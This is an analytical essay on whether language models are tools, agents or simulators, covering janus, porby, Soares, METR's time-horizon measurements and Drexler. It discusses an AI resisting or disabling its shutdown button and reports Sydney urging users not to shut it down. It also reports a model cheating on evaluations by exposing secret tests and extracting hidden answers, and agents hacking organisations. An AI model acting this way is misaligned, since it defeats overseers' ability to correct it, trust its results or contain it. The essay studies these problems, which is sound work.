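Yudkowsky and Soares kept their old categories and explained why GPT-3 didn't yet behave as they expected a powerful AI to. In *Simulators*, an essay posted on LessWrong in September 2022, a pseudonymous writer called janus argued instead that GPT-3 and similar models were neither agents nor tools, and that people who treated them as either would expect the wrong things from them. At the time, janus worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company, and had used the original GPT-3 to write continuous texts up to hundreds of pages long. The essay is about base models because ChatGPT didn't exist yet.

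Bostrom had supplied most of the categories. In *Superintelligence* he distinguished oracles and tools from genies, which carry out a command and wait for the next one, and sovereigns, which pursue long-term aims on their own. The three posts by Armstrong on LessWrong's list of writing about tool AI date from 2012, 2014 and 2015, before GPT-3 could be compared with the old categories.

### Agent, oracle, tool or imitator

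In most of the older arguments, an agent has one goal and keeps it. GPT-3 can write as someone with a goal, but it will write as that person's enemy just as readily, and it drops both when the scene changes. The philosopher David Chalmers compared GPT-3 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents.

Some people defended the agent label by saying that GPT-3 has a single goal, to predict text well. janus replied that such an agent would try to make its text easier to predict, for example by steering towards dull and repetitive passages, and would try to stop people from switching it off. OpenAI's training didn't reward either behavior. During training, GPT-3 only assigns probabilities to the next token of a text that already exists, and its guesses don't affect which token comes next.

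janus contrasted this with an image generator that learns by trying to fool a second network. One such program always draws anime characters in poses that hide their hands. Hands are hard to draw, so the program does better if it avoids them, and it can avoid them because it chooses which pictures the second network sees. GPT-3 had no such choice in training.

The scoring rule also differs from a goal in the usual sense. For each token, the model pays a penalty of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Suppose that after a certain question people write "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. If the model gives "yes" a probability of *q*, its average penalty is

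−0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*)

If people answer a question "yes" 70% of the time, a language model's average loss is lowest when it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. The loss is then about 0.61, using natural logarithms, compared with about 1.39 at a probability of 0.99. The model therefore does best by matching how often people write each answer, while a program designed to be right as often as possible would say "yes" every time. The same rule rewards the model for predicting people's mistakes, bad plans and changes of mind.

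GPT-3 is also not an oracle, because an oracle is supposed to give true answers, while GPT-3 responds to a question with text that would plausibly come next, which may be a common misconception, a joke or another question. If it always told the truth, it would be worse at predicting internet text. A user can get it to behave like an oracle by typing a list of correctly answered questions and letting it continue the list. janus thought that researchers who tested it this way often underrated it, because a low score may only mean that the prompt was poor.

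The oracle idea may also lead people to ask for a finished answer when they should ask for the work behind it. Someone who wants help with AI safety could prompt the model with the title of a paper from the distant future that solves the problem. janus doubted this would work well with a model of limited ability, because a finished paper rarely presents ideas in an order in which anyone could discover them. janus recommended getting the model to write out a search for the answer instead. The later success of reasoning models supports this advice.

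janus was least convincing about tools. The essay defines a tool as a system optimised for one specific task, and objects that nobody optimised GPT-3 for any of the tasks people use it for. But Karnofsky had proposed a general tool. janus was right that GPT-3 is not the machine he described, since it ranks continuations by how likely they are and not by how well they would serve the user. One of Karnofsky's defenders could still reply that it has the feature he cared about most, which is that it leaves the action to a person.

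The remaining possibility was that GPT-3 is an imitator. Researchers call training a program to copy a skilled operator "behaviour cloning", and janus accepted that this describes GPT-3's training. But the term suggests that the program copies one person and can't do better than that person. GPT-3 can continue prompts unlike anything in its training data by combining things it learned from many texts. A predictor can also outperform its training examples, as the Decision Transformer did when it was trained on random walks.

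### One rule and many characters

janus proposed calling the model a "simulator" and the things that appear in its text "simulacra". The simulator is a rule that takes the text so far and gives probabilities for the next token. The simulacra are whatever the text describes or speaks for, such as a doctor, a chess game or a thunderstorm. janus compared the rule to the laws of physics, which apply equally to a rock and to a person with ambitions. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics have not mastered the course.

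Suppose a user gives the same base model two prompts. The first is the opening of an encyclopaedia entry on lighthouses, which the model continues with paragraphs about lamps, lenses and the height of towers. Nobody would call the result an agent. The second is the opening of a novel in which the steward of a country house learns that his employer will sign a new will on Friday, leaving him nothing. The model may have the steward flatter the nurse, hide a letter and prepare a lie for the lawyer. If the user adds a sentence in which the lawyer arrives a day early, the steward changes his plan, so he wants the house in Soares's behavioural sense.

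The network is the same in both cases, and it doesn't pursue the steward's goals. Schemers in novels often get caught, so in the next chapter the model may well write that the nurse finds the letter. janus generalised this as the prediction orthogonality thesis: a model trained only to predict can produce agents with any goal and any level of skill up to the model's own.

If this is right, Karnofsky's no-motive claim may be true of the rule but not of the characters that users deal with. The steward's letters are harmless in a novel, but if someone connects the model to an email account, other software will send them. A user might also get a scheming character by accident, if a prompt resembles the opening of a story about a treacherous machine. A rule that can produce a lying character on request doesn't provide the trustworthy answers Karnofsky wanted.

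The user still has some control, because they write the prompt and can end the scene at any time, and the model's training never rewarded it for preventing this. janus thought this made a base model easier to correct than an agent with a fixed goal. But a reviewer who admired the essay thought it also gave people a new reason to worry. The reviewer thought safety researchers were so occupied with elaborate ways a machine might secretly pursue alien goals that they neglected a simpler possibility, an AI that does bad things for recognisable human reasons because it imitates humans.

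### Whether the model simulates anything

Another reviewer thought the essay's central thesis was wrong, because predicting text does not require a model to simulate whoever wrote it. His best example involves a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of text. Calculating the code is easy, but recovering the text from it is practically impossible. Suppose a web page gives the code first and the original text second. The page's author started with the text and calculated the code from it. A model reading from left to right has to guess the text from the code, which is much harder than anything the page's author did, and simulating the author would not help.

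Defenders answered that janus had made almost no claim about what happens inside the network. They took the simulation to be only the text growing one token at a time, with the network supplying the rule for each step. The reviewer then objected that this description was too loose to predict anything. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, also plays out a game move by move, and calling it a simulator teaches us little. One defender replied that you can't give AlphaZero the first twenty moves of a game by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen and have it continue in his style. A base model trained on enough games might do that, since it learned from many different players and has to infer which kind it is following.

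The defenders' version produces a usable rule for forecasting what a base model will write. The forecaster works out what sort of person or process probably produced the text so far, then predicts what that source would write next. One researcher who defended the rule called it only a first approximation. It fails, for instance, if the text so far comes from someone who has the factors of an enormous number and is about to write them down, because the model can't calculate them.

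The critical reviewer had seen people draw much stronger conclusions from the essay, for example that language models could never outperform humans because they only simulate them, or that making them larger carried no risk. Neither conclusion follows from the forecasting rule. janus later wrote that the essay was mostly obvious and uncontroversial, which is a fair description of the defenders' version. That version is enough to show that "is GPT-3 an agent?" is an ambiguous question, but it includes too little about the network to show that the network has no goals of its own.

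### Models trained to get results

The essay's argument is also harder to apply to later models. A defender of janus described the assistant in ChatGPT as one more character, which further training makes the model play by default. That is reasonable, but janus had listed the effect of training on human ratings as an open question, and had explained GPT-3's lack of motives by pointing out that it never wrote anything during training and that nobody rewarded it for the consequences of its words.

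Neither is true of an assistant model, which writes whole answers during training and learns from their ratings. In this respect it is more like the program that hides hands than like GPT-3, because it can learn to avoid subjects on which its answers would be rated poorly. Reasoning models differ even more from GPT-3, because they can write thousands of words before a checker marks the result. By janus's own reasoning, one should be less confident that these models lack goals.

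The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 illustrate the difficulty. Someone could still call them characters, but they kept their goal when the scene changed, while GPT-3's characters drop theirs. If training can make a character this persistent, the distinction between the character and the rule does little to protect users.

### Goal agnosticism

Another pseudonymous writer, porby, tried to preserve the reassuring part of the simulator view by restating it as a property that a system could have or lose. In a 2023 *FAQ* on "goal agnosticism", porby set two conditions for a system to have this property. The first is that nobody can usefully describe the system as having unconditional preferences about the outside world, meaning preferences it has whatever its input. The second is that a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being that of a dangerously capable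 agent that resists correction. The chance porby called negligible is closer to that of guessing a block of text from its hash than to 0.1%.

A calculator meets both conditions. It can be part of a larger machine that pursues a goal, and porby said that whether the result is a tool depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The calculator is still a tool, but the larger machine is not. Much the same is true of a base model inside a language model agent.

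porby explained the need for the second condition with two imaginary programs, InertBot, which does nothing, and DevilBot, which tries to bring about the worst possible outcomes. Put both in one machine with a switch. The machine has no unconditional preferences, because its behaviour depends on the switch, but nobody would want it in the house. A language model is more like a machine with an enormous number of switch positions, hardly any of which produce a DevilBot. porby used 10⁵⁰⁰ positions as an illustration, with one bad one among them.

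The rarity of bad positions is only limited reassurance, because people don't choose prompts at random. If one position in 10⁵⁰⁰ is bad, a random search will never find it, but a person who can describe a villain in English may get close on the first try. porby admitted this, and the *FAQ* says a strong system of this kind would be riskier than nuclear weapons. In a comment on the *FAQ*, porby estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 30%, with misuse making up 75% to 80% of that.

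porby's argument about how training produces goal agnosticism is more convincing. Imagine a model that learns to predict both ordinary chess and antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces. If a liking for losing pieces affects its predictions in an ordinary game, it will predict bad moves and pay a penalty, so training ties each preference to the right kind of game. Add thousands of other games, arguments, recipes and computer programs, and there is hardly any preference left that would improve predictions everywhere. This makes it plausible that a base model has no overall goal. porby didn't claim to have proved it, and said small experiments could not prove it for future models, although evidence against it from such experiments would be a huge update.

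The same reasoning implies that some kinds of training are riskier than others. porby described a simulated walking figure that gets 100 points if it crosses a line and nothing otherwise. It might flop along like a fish, or find a bug that launches it sideways at great speed, because the reward depends only on where it ends up. If it also earns points at every step for moving like a human, it has far fewer strange solutions available. Text prediction is closer to the second case because the model is scored on every token.

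Rewarding a model only for a correct final answer to a maths problem is closer to the first. porby thought the assistants of 2023 had probably moved only slightly away from goal agnosticism, but warned about heavy training on distant rewards when the model was already very capable. porby guessed that this would make models useless before it made them dangerous, and preferred that developers not try it. Developers did try it, and the resulting reasoning models were more useful than their predecessors. The *FAQ* was right about which kind of training to watch, but its guess that models would become useless first now looks too hopeful.

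Goal agnosticism describes what Karnofsky wanted better than his rule about displaying results does, because it covers what the system is disposed to do and not only whether a person decides to act on the results. porby treated it as a matter of degree: the more a system acts on preferences that it has regardless of the prompt, the less tool-like it is. But porby gave no procedure for measuring this, so someone would have to decide how many prompts to try and which persistent habits count as preferences about the world. Trying to keep every conversation going might count, but being polite in every conversation probably does not.

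### Screwdrivers and road trips

Another way to repair the distinction is to start from ordinary tools. *What is a Tool?* (johnswentworth, 2024) defines a tool as something that makes a group of similar gaps in people's plans easy to fill. Somebody driving from San Francisco to Las Vegas, for example, may choose the main roads in advance and leave the petrol stops for later, expecting them to be easy to sort out. Similar gaps turn up in many plans. Many repairs include a step in which somebody has to remove a screw, and a screwdriver makes all those steps easy.

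So whether something is a tool depends partly on how it is used. People may not understand what an odd kitchen gadget is until they see someone use it. A tool must also not interfere with the rest of the user's plan. A screwdriver that shot flames out of its handle would still turn screws, but a carpenter could not use it inside a wooden house.

*What is a Tool?* does not discuss AI, but its account of tools applies quite easily to language models. A person who plans a conference and asks a model to shorten the invitation is using it to fill a gap in her plan. If she asks it to run the conference, the model makes the plan, and she may fill gaps in it, such as when it needs a signature. The same model can therefore be a tool in one task and something else in another, which fits Gwern's remark that the line is slippery.

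The requirement about side effects is useful because Karnofsky's test has no such requirement. An adviser that leaves every decision to its users but gradually makes them dependent on it passes Karnofsky's test and arguably fails this one. However, the side effects of advice may take years to appear, unlike the flames a carpenter can see, and Armstrong had already warned in 2012 that people can't work out a plan's consequences from its steps. The account is also unfinished. johnswentworth said that explaining why different people's plans should have the same gaps was a wide-open problem. One commenter asked what the gaps added, since a step is hardly a gap if somebody already owns a tool for it.

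### Betting without a definition

People have complained since the dispute began that nobody has defined the difference between a "tool" and an "agent." A reader commenting on Karnofsky's 2012 essay asked for an exact explanation of the difference that used neither word. The reader could not see what would make a machine one rather than the other if engineers gave it a goal and ordered it to reach that goal.

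Eleven years later, the question came up again in the comments on Soares's essay on wanting. The commenter who offered a bet about AI novelists gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI could write novels that won at least half of blind comparisons with random novels from a typical American bookshop. If so, he was 85% confident that systems about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it, but he admitted that he did not know how to define "tool-like" in a way Soares would accept.

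The sceptic who answered him thought their disagreement was almost entirely about this missing definition. He compared the problem to distinguishing living from non-living matter, and doubted that anyone yet understood why some arrangements of matter seem to want things while others only follow a path. He thought that demanding a precise test too early would confuse people more than it helped them.

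The commenter replied that a bet needs judges more than a theory. AI researchers could rate how much a system seems to want things, and the two sides could call off the bet if the ratings were unclear. He also asked how anyone could learn from evidence without knowing what it would look like, and pointed out that Soares must have relied on some evidence when he decided that GPT-4 did not want much. This is a good reply to the claim that no test is possible yet. People could tell a dog from a stone before they had any biology, and raters would probably agree about a calculator or about the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Raters would have more trouble with an assistant that behaves well in every conversation, because they would expect good behaviour both from a system with no goals of its own and from one with a reason to hide its goals.

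## The 2023 forum question on who had predicted better

Less than four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Ben West, who then helped run the Centre for Effective Altruism, posted *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (West, 2023) on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. He asked readers whether they could now tell whose predictions had been right. He had seen people on Twitter say that nobody should trust Yudkowsky because he had made bad predictions. He also wanted to know whether safety plans that rely on AI being tool-like were promising.

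West quoted Karnofsky's claim that a tool should be the default picture of general AI. He also quoted Yudkowsky's replies that tool AI is not trivial and not obviously how people will build general AI, and Gwern's claim that tools will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than agents. Yudkowsky's replies would be correct under almost any outcome, because even if most AI systems turned out to be tools, it would not follow that this had been obvious in 2012. Gwern's claim was riskier because it could be wrong about intelligence, efficiency or value. Simply counting correct statements therefore favours the author who made the most cautious claims.

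### Points for both sides, or for neither

One reader of the LessWrong thread gave Karnofsky points for "sort of foreseeing the generative AI boom" so early, but thought Gwern was ultimately winning because people were rushing to turn the new models into agents. This is generous to Karnofsky, who had not pictured a program that continues text. The judgment about Gwern looks better now, since coding agents became a serious business within about two years.

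JP Addison, who worked on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought both sides had been fairly wrong. He wrote that AI had become much more general than the tool side would have predicted, yet was "extremely non-agentic". This surprised him, because he would have expected a system to need agency to become so capable. He was tempted to call it a draw, but after rereading Karnofsky's essay he decided that it argued only that AI need not be an agent, which fitted the AI of 2023. He still expected agents to arrive later.

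Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to the phrase "extremely non-agentic". He pointed out that language models predict humans, who are quite agentic. Many people had talked to Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and found it trying to persuade them not to shut it down. Addison answered that GPT-4 was agentic compared with a rock, but much less agentic than he had expected a system that could pass a law school admission test to be. ARC Evals, a group that tested GPT-4 before its release, seemed to have had to coax it into showing even rudimentary agency.

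Addison described GPT-4 accurately, but his criticism of the tool AI advocates is weaker. Karnofsky's claim was about general AI, so GPT-4's range was not evidence against it. Addison's surprise is stronger evidence against Gwern's argument that programs need to act to become very intelligent.

Another reader, RobertM, thought the distinction between tools and agents was confused and close to irrelevant for safety. He argued that an answer is useful when it lets people steer the future towards a narrow target, so an AI that makes better plans than people must be aiming at something, whether or not anybody connects it to the world. He added that people on the internet had shown they would soon connect it themselves. janus had also rejected both labels in *Simulators*, but for nearly the opposite reason, that base models do not aim at any one thing.

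RobertM was unsure how to judge the old predictions but thought that progress to date supported him. It is hard to see how, because his argument is about systems that plan better than people, and GPT-4 did not. People quickly built agents on top of GPT-4, which shows that tools do not stay tools for long, but that is a different claim from his.

Buck Shlegeris of the safety group Redwood Research added that Karnofsky's beliefs had changed a lot since 2012. Any credit readers gave Karnofsky's essay was therefore for a position he no longer fully held.

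### The broom and the cauldron

The longest argument on LessWrong began with an aside from the reader who thought Gwern was winning. This reader said that getting a language model agent to do what its user intends seemed, with some caveats, about as hard as stating the intention in plain English. Someone pointed out in reply that this fitted badly with an example Soares had used six years earlier.

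Soares had given a talk at Google in 2017, which appears in edited form as MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. He took his example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water and the broom floods the room. Soares imagined that Mickey had written a program with this scoring function:

U = 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if it is empty

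The broom looks through its available actions, predicts the result of each, and carries out one with a high expected value of U. Karnofsky sent Tallinn nearly the same program in 2011, but its last line prints the action instead of carrying it out.

The program has two faults. First, Mickey left out most of what he cares about, so the broom loses no points for flooding the workshop. Soares suggested, half in jest, that a fuller list might give −10 for a flood, −1,000,000 for a death and +0.2 if the result is funny. Second, the broom keeps fetching water in case the cauldron leaks, even though its goal sounds modest. If it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and another bucket would make it 99.95% sure, fetching the bucket raises the expected score by 0.0005, and U contains nothing to offset that gain.

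Mickey also can't rely on switching the broom off. If the broom can foresee that a shutdown would lower its score, it has a reason to prevent one. Mickey might add a rule that gives the broom 1 point for being suspended whenever somebody has pressed a button. But then the broom has a reason to influence whether anyone presses the button, depending on which point is easier to earn.

Soares described one more repair, which corrects the score for being suspended so that the broom expects the same total either way. If it expects 0.9 from filling the cauldron and 1 from being suspended, the correction is −0.1. The broom then gains nothing by interfering with the button, but it has no reason to keep the button working either. It will readily approve a software update that deletes the button's code, or build helpers that ignore the button. Soares said nobody had yet found a way to let people press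 the button, give the broom no reason to control it, and make the broom keep it working.

Later in the talk, Soares applied the same worry to something very like a tool, an imaginary box that accepts any mathematical function and returns an input that makes the function's output extremely large. Although the box never acts on the world, he did not know how to use it to develop a new technology without causing a catastrophe, because he would first have to write down a function that leaves out nothing important. In a note, he added that people did know how to use such a box to mine bitcoin or prove theorems.

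The LessWrong commenter asked readers to imagine someone telling "RobotGPT", a language model with a body, to fill the cauldron. The commenter wrote that hardly anyone would doubt that a few small technical steps could produce a robot that does this without flooding the room or killing anyone, and stops when asked. ChatGPT already handled most requests this sensibly. If the *Fantasia* story were basically right, GPT-4 should have made many silly mistakes by taking instructions too literally, and it mostly did not. Someone else gave an early example, PaLM-SayCan, a 2022 Google system in which a language model chose the steps for a real robot.

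### What GPT-4's common sense refuted

Someone who had worked with Soares and Yudkowsky on the cauldron write-ups later said that critics had misunderstood them. The aim, this person said, was to show that nobody could write down, even in theory, a simple description of an optimiser that fills a bucket and then stops, not to ask when a neural network might fill one. The commenter who had raised the objection was unpersuaded, and replied that GPT-4 was roughly a general AI and that MIRI had claimed not to know how to make a general AI do mundane tasks safely.

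The text of the talk supports each of them in part. Soares said that resistance to shutdown was realistic "for systems that are sufficiently good at modeling their environment", which GPT-4 arguably was not. He also asked what a generally intelligent system would do when running Mickey's program. GPT-4 does not run that program, so it does not refute his reasoning about it. But he also called the flooded room a pretty realistic depiction of AI, which makes sense only if he expected general AI to work roughly as Mickey's program does. Karnofsky had expected something similar in 2012, and GPT-4 was evidence against both expectations.

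In October 2023, Matthew Barnett made a more careful case against MIRI in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He distinguished the problem of specifying what people value, in a form that someone can consult and a machine could use, from the problem of making an AI care about it. He accepted that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values. But he read MIRI as also saying that specifying those values would be hard, and he argued that GPT-4 had made this much easier. Anybody could describe an outcome to the model, ask whether it was good or bad, and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's.

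Barnett had good evidence for this reading. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". When somebody joked in 2010 that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, Yudkowsky replied "Well said". Barnett also quoted Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who admitted that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted language ability like GPT-3's or GPT-4's so early, and that this had updated some of their models of AI.

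But MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett also quoted, warned that building a system smart enough to work out its makers' intentions is not enough, because the system must also pursue them. So MIRI had identified the problem of making an AI care about those intentions before GPT-4 largely solved the easier problem of understanding them.

In the dialogue *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, the more optimistic character calls language models' common sense "a statistical mirror of human common sense" and finds this reassuring. When SayCan turns "I spilled something; can you help?" into finding a sponge and bringing it to the user, it follows steps that a person would take, because people wrote its training text. But if the common sense comes from imitating people, there may be less reason for reassurance as developers rely less on imitation and more on rewards for results. One LessWrong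 commenter on West's question wrote that none of this matters "if someone trains a hyperdesperate superplanning simplewanter", meaning a superb planner that badly wants one simple thing.

Nobody has trained that, but a model from 2026 does show that common sense about words can exist without good behaviour. On 26 June, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It counted as cheating any exploitation of bugs in the test or use of methods that the task disallowed. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests its work had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

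This looks like the broom's behaviour, since the model pursued a score at the expense of its purpose. The cause is probably different. The broom had only Mickey's bad formula, while GPT-5.6 Sol could read instructions in English and presumably understood many of the rules it broke. METR cautioned that the wording of tasks and prompts also affects how often a model cheats, so some cases may be less blatant than others. Still, these are not the mistakes of a machine that takes "fill the cauldron" too literally. GPT-4 and its successors showed that general AIs don't normally fail by being too literal, but an AI could still understand what people meant and do something else, as has already happened in a mild form.

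### A test for April 2028

Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, gave the most confident answer to West. He thought it was clear that AI development was heading by default towards the kind of agents that MIRI had worried about, and that people would have to coordinate if they wanted to avoid building them. He was also the only one in West's thread to say what would prove him wrong. On 10 April 2023 he wrote that he would count himself "very wrong and very surprised" if four things were true in five years' time:

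- the most general leading systems are still basically autocomplete
- they cannot take long series of actions, responding to new input each time, with people out of the loop
- they cannot learn online, meaning continually from experience while in use
- none of this is because people coordinated to slow down progress towards agents.

As he phrased it, he loses only if all four conditions hold. A single system that can work through a long series of actions by itself would keep him from losing, even if it never learns online. That makes the test easy to pass for someone who expected agents, although it looked harder in April 2023, when AutoGPT was little more than a week old and mostly failed.

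Whether the systems are "still basically autocomplete" depends on what "autocomplete" means. The leading models of 2026 still produce text one token at a time, as GPT-3 did, but developers now also train them by reinforcement learning to get results and connect them to software that carries out their commands. Kokotajlo's next two conditions suggest that he was contrasting autocomplete with systems that act and learn, so the rest of the test matters more than whether the word still fits.

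### How METR measures long tasks

The best-known evidence on long series of actions comes from METR, which grew out of ARC Evals, the group that had tested GPT-4. West later joined it and helped write the paper that introduced its main measure, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents, normally six times each, and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. One can write the curve as

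chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a person takes, *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Take an invented model with a horizon of four hours and *k* = 1. It has an 80% chance on a task that takes a person one hour, and a 20% chance on one that takes sixteen.

The 50% is an average across tasks, and the agent's success rate on a single task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

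The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon is still relevant to Kokotajlo's condition, because the agent has to get through each task step by step without a person's help. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes another fault.

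In January 2026 METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks. These are some of the results, in minutes:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, more than 270 times that of GPT-4, which Addison had found passive.

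METR warned at the same time that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. To estimate a model's horizon, it needs tasks that the model often fails, and it was running out of them. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because the result depended on how METR counted the model's cheating. Its horizon was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded (with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

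Outside analysts have also found problems with the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold improvements. This makes the early progress after GPT-4 look less impressive, but the later progress, which is what matters for long series of actions, was in the harder range.

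*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on LessWrong in November, examined the effect of errors in the human times. The time it takes horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, so 16 hours might really be 37 hours or 7, which is still more than enough for Kokotajlo's test.

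### Clean tasks and ordinary work

A more serious doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work. They come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR designed them to be self-contained, with results that a computer can check. The people it timed were also new to the task, so they were slower than someone who knows the project would be. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the overall quality of the work than when an automatic check does.

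In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compared METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He concluded that the tasks AI could handle in real research were far shorter than the chart implied. The length of task that AI could complete with an 80% success rate in OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. Naam made the same complaint about *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario whose lead author was Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo could easily pass his 2023 test and still have been too bold in later forecasts.

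METR has tried to deal with some of this. On 20 November it published tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarised a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

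Kokotajlo's condition, however, is only about whether leading systems can take a long series of actions without people, regardless of their judgment or the quality of the result. They can already do this, and the evidence isn't limited to METR's tasks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept projects going for days without anyone's help. The outcome that he said would prove him very wrong will therefore not occur unless the agents of 2026 disappear before April 2028.

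This is weaker support for the other half of his answer, that agents are the default, because a company can have capable agents and still keep people in charge of them. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported in November that AI had helped Anthropic make about two years of progress in one. But human researchers still controlled the process, and much of the gain came from using the models as research assistants. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would play a larger role soon. Until it does, some of the most advanced AI in the world is being used in a way that partly resembles the tool AI Karnofsky described.

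### Learning on the job

AI has progressed least on the online learning part of the test. Kokotajlo did not define the term. In a loose sense, GPT-3 could already learn online in 2020, because it picked up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. He presumably meant something stronger, since in 2023 he treated online learning as an ability that systems might still lack in 2028. In the usual technical sense, a system learns online if its parameters change as new experience comes in, so that it retains what it learned without being given the same information again.

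Companies normally leave a leading language model's weights fixed from its release until the next version, so a user's correction doesn't change the model itself. Developers get around this with memory systems, which save notes from earlier sessions and put the relevant ones back into the prompt. An agent that keeps good notes can improve over a long project. The Hugging Face agents did something similar when they left messages for later agents. But in some kinds of work notes are a poor substitute for practice, as they would be for a violin student who forgot every lesson.

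There are partial exceptions. Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, said in September 2025 that it was updating the model behind its code suggestions several times a day, based on which suggestions users accepted. That is close to online learning, but the model does one narrow job and is not among the "most-AGI-ish" systems Kokotajlo had in mind. Researchers have also built experimental models that adjust some of their weights as they process text. The condition arguably still holds in late 2026 if learning is meant in the strict sense, but not if saved notes count as learning.

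Gwern had argued that agents would become more intelligent because they choose their own experiences and learn from them. An agent with fixed weights can gather new information while it works, but most of the improvement in its abilities has to wait until its developer trains another model. This limit matters more to Gwern's argument than to Kokotajlo's, which needs only one condition to fail.

The remaining condition, about coordination, would excuse Kokotajlo if there were no agents because people had agreed not to build them, but agents exist. Companies began to discuss slowing down in 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents hacked other organisations. Dario Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown of the most advanced AI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.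 Amodei's proposal concerned the pace of AI development rather than building tools instead of agents, so it would not test Kokotajlo's belief that only coordination could keep AI a tool.

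## Drexler: AI services reconsidered after language models

In the 2023 post, West also asked whether safety plans that rely on tool-like AI were promising. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, had written one of the most detailed plans of this kind. He circulated it in online documents from 2016 to 2018, while he worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and published them as a book-length report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, in January 2019 (Drexler, 2019). A month later OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3.

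### General ability from many services

Drexler thought that writers on AI safety had modelled advanced AI too closely on a human mind with goals. He started instead from the services AI systems provide to people, such as translation, image recognition and search. In his favourite example, a translation system would do better if it knew a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, perhaps more than any person. But its job would still be to turn one text into another and then stop. If its makers trained it for both quality and efficiency, it would do worse if it spent computation on anything else. Scott Alexander's 2019 *Book Review* of the report described a superintelligent Google Translate that could handle multilingual puns but would still be just a translation app.

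Drexler argued that a collection of such services would be general if it included the service of developing new ones. Suppose a hospital wants software to read a new kind of scan. One system interprets the request and gets details from the doctors. Others suggest designs, train a candidate, test it, and monitor how it performs once doctors use it. None of these systems has to rewrite itself or pursue goals for the hospital's future. Drexler called this arrangement Comprehensive AI Services and thought it could eventually do anything that people expected of a general agent.

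AI research also consists of tasks, so the same services could speed up AI development. Karnofsky had suggested in 2012 that a self-improving program could stop after a fixed number of rounds. In Drexler's account, stable systems build other stable systems and progress happens across the industry as a whole, so no program needs to improve itself.

### How a service differs from Karnofsky's tool

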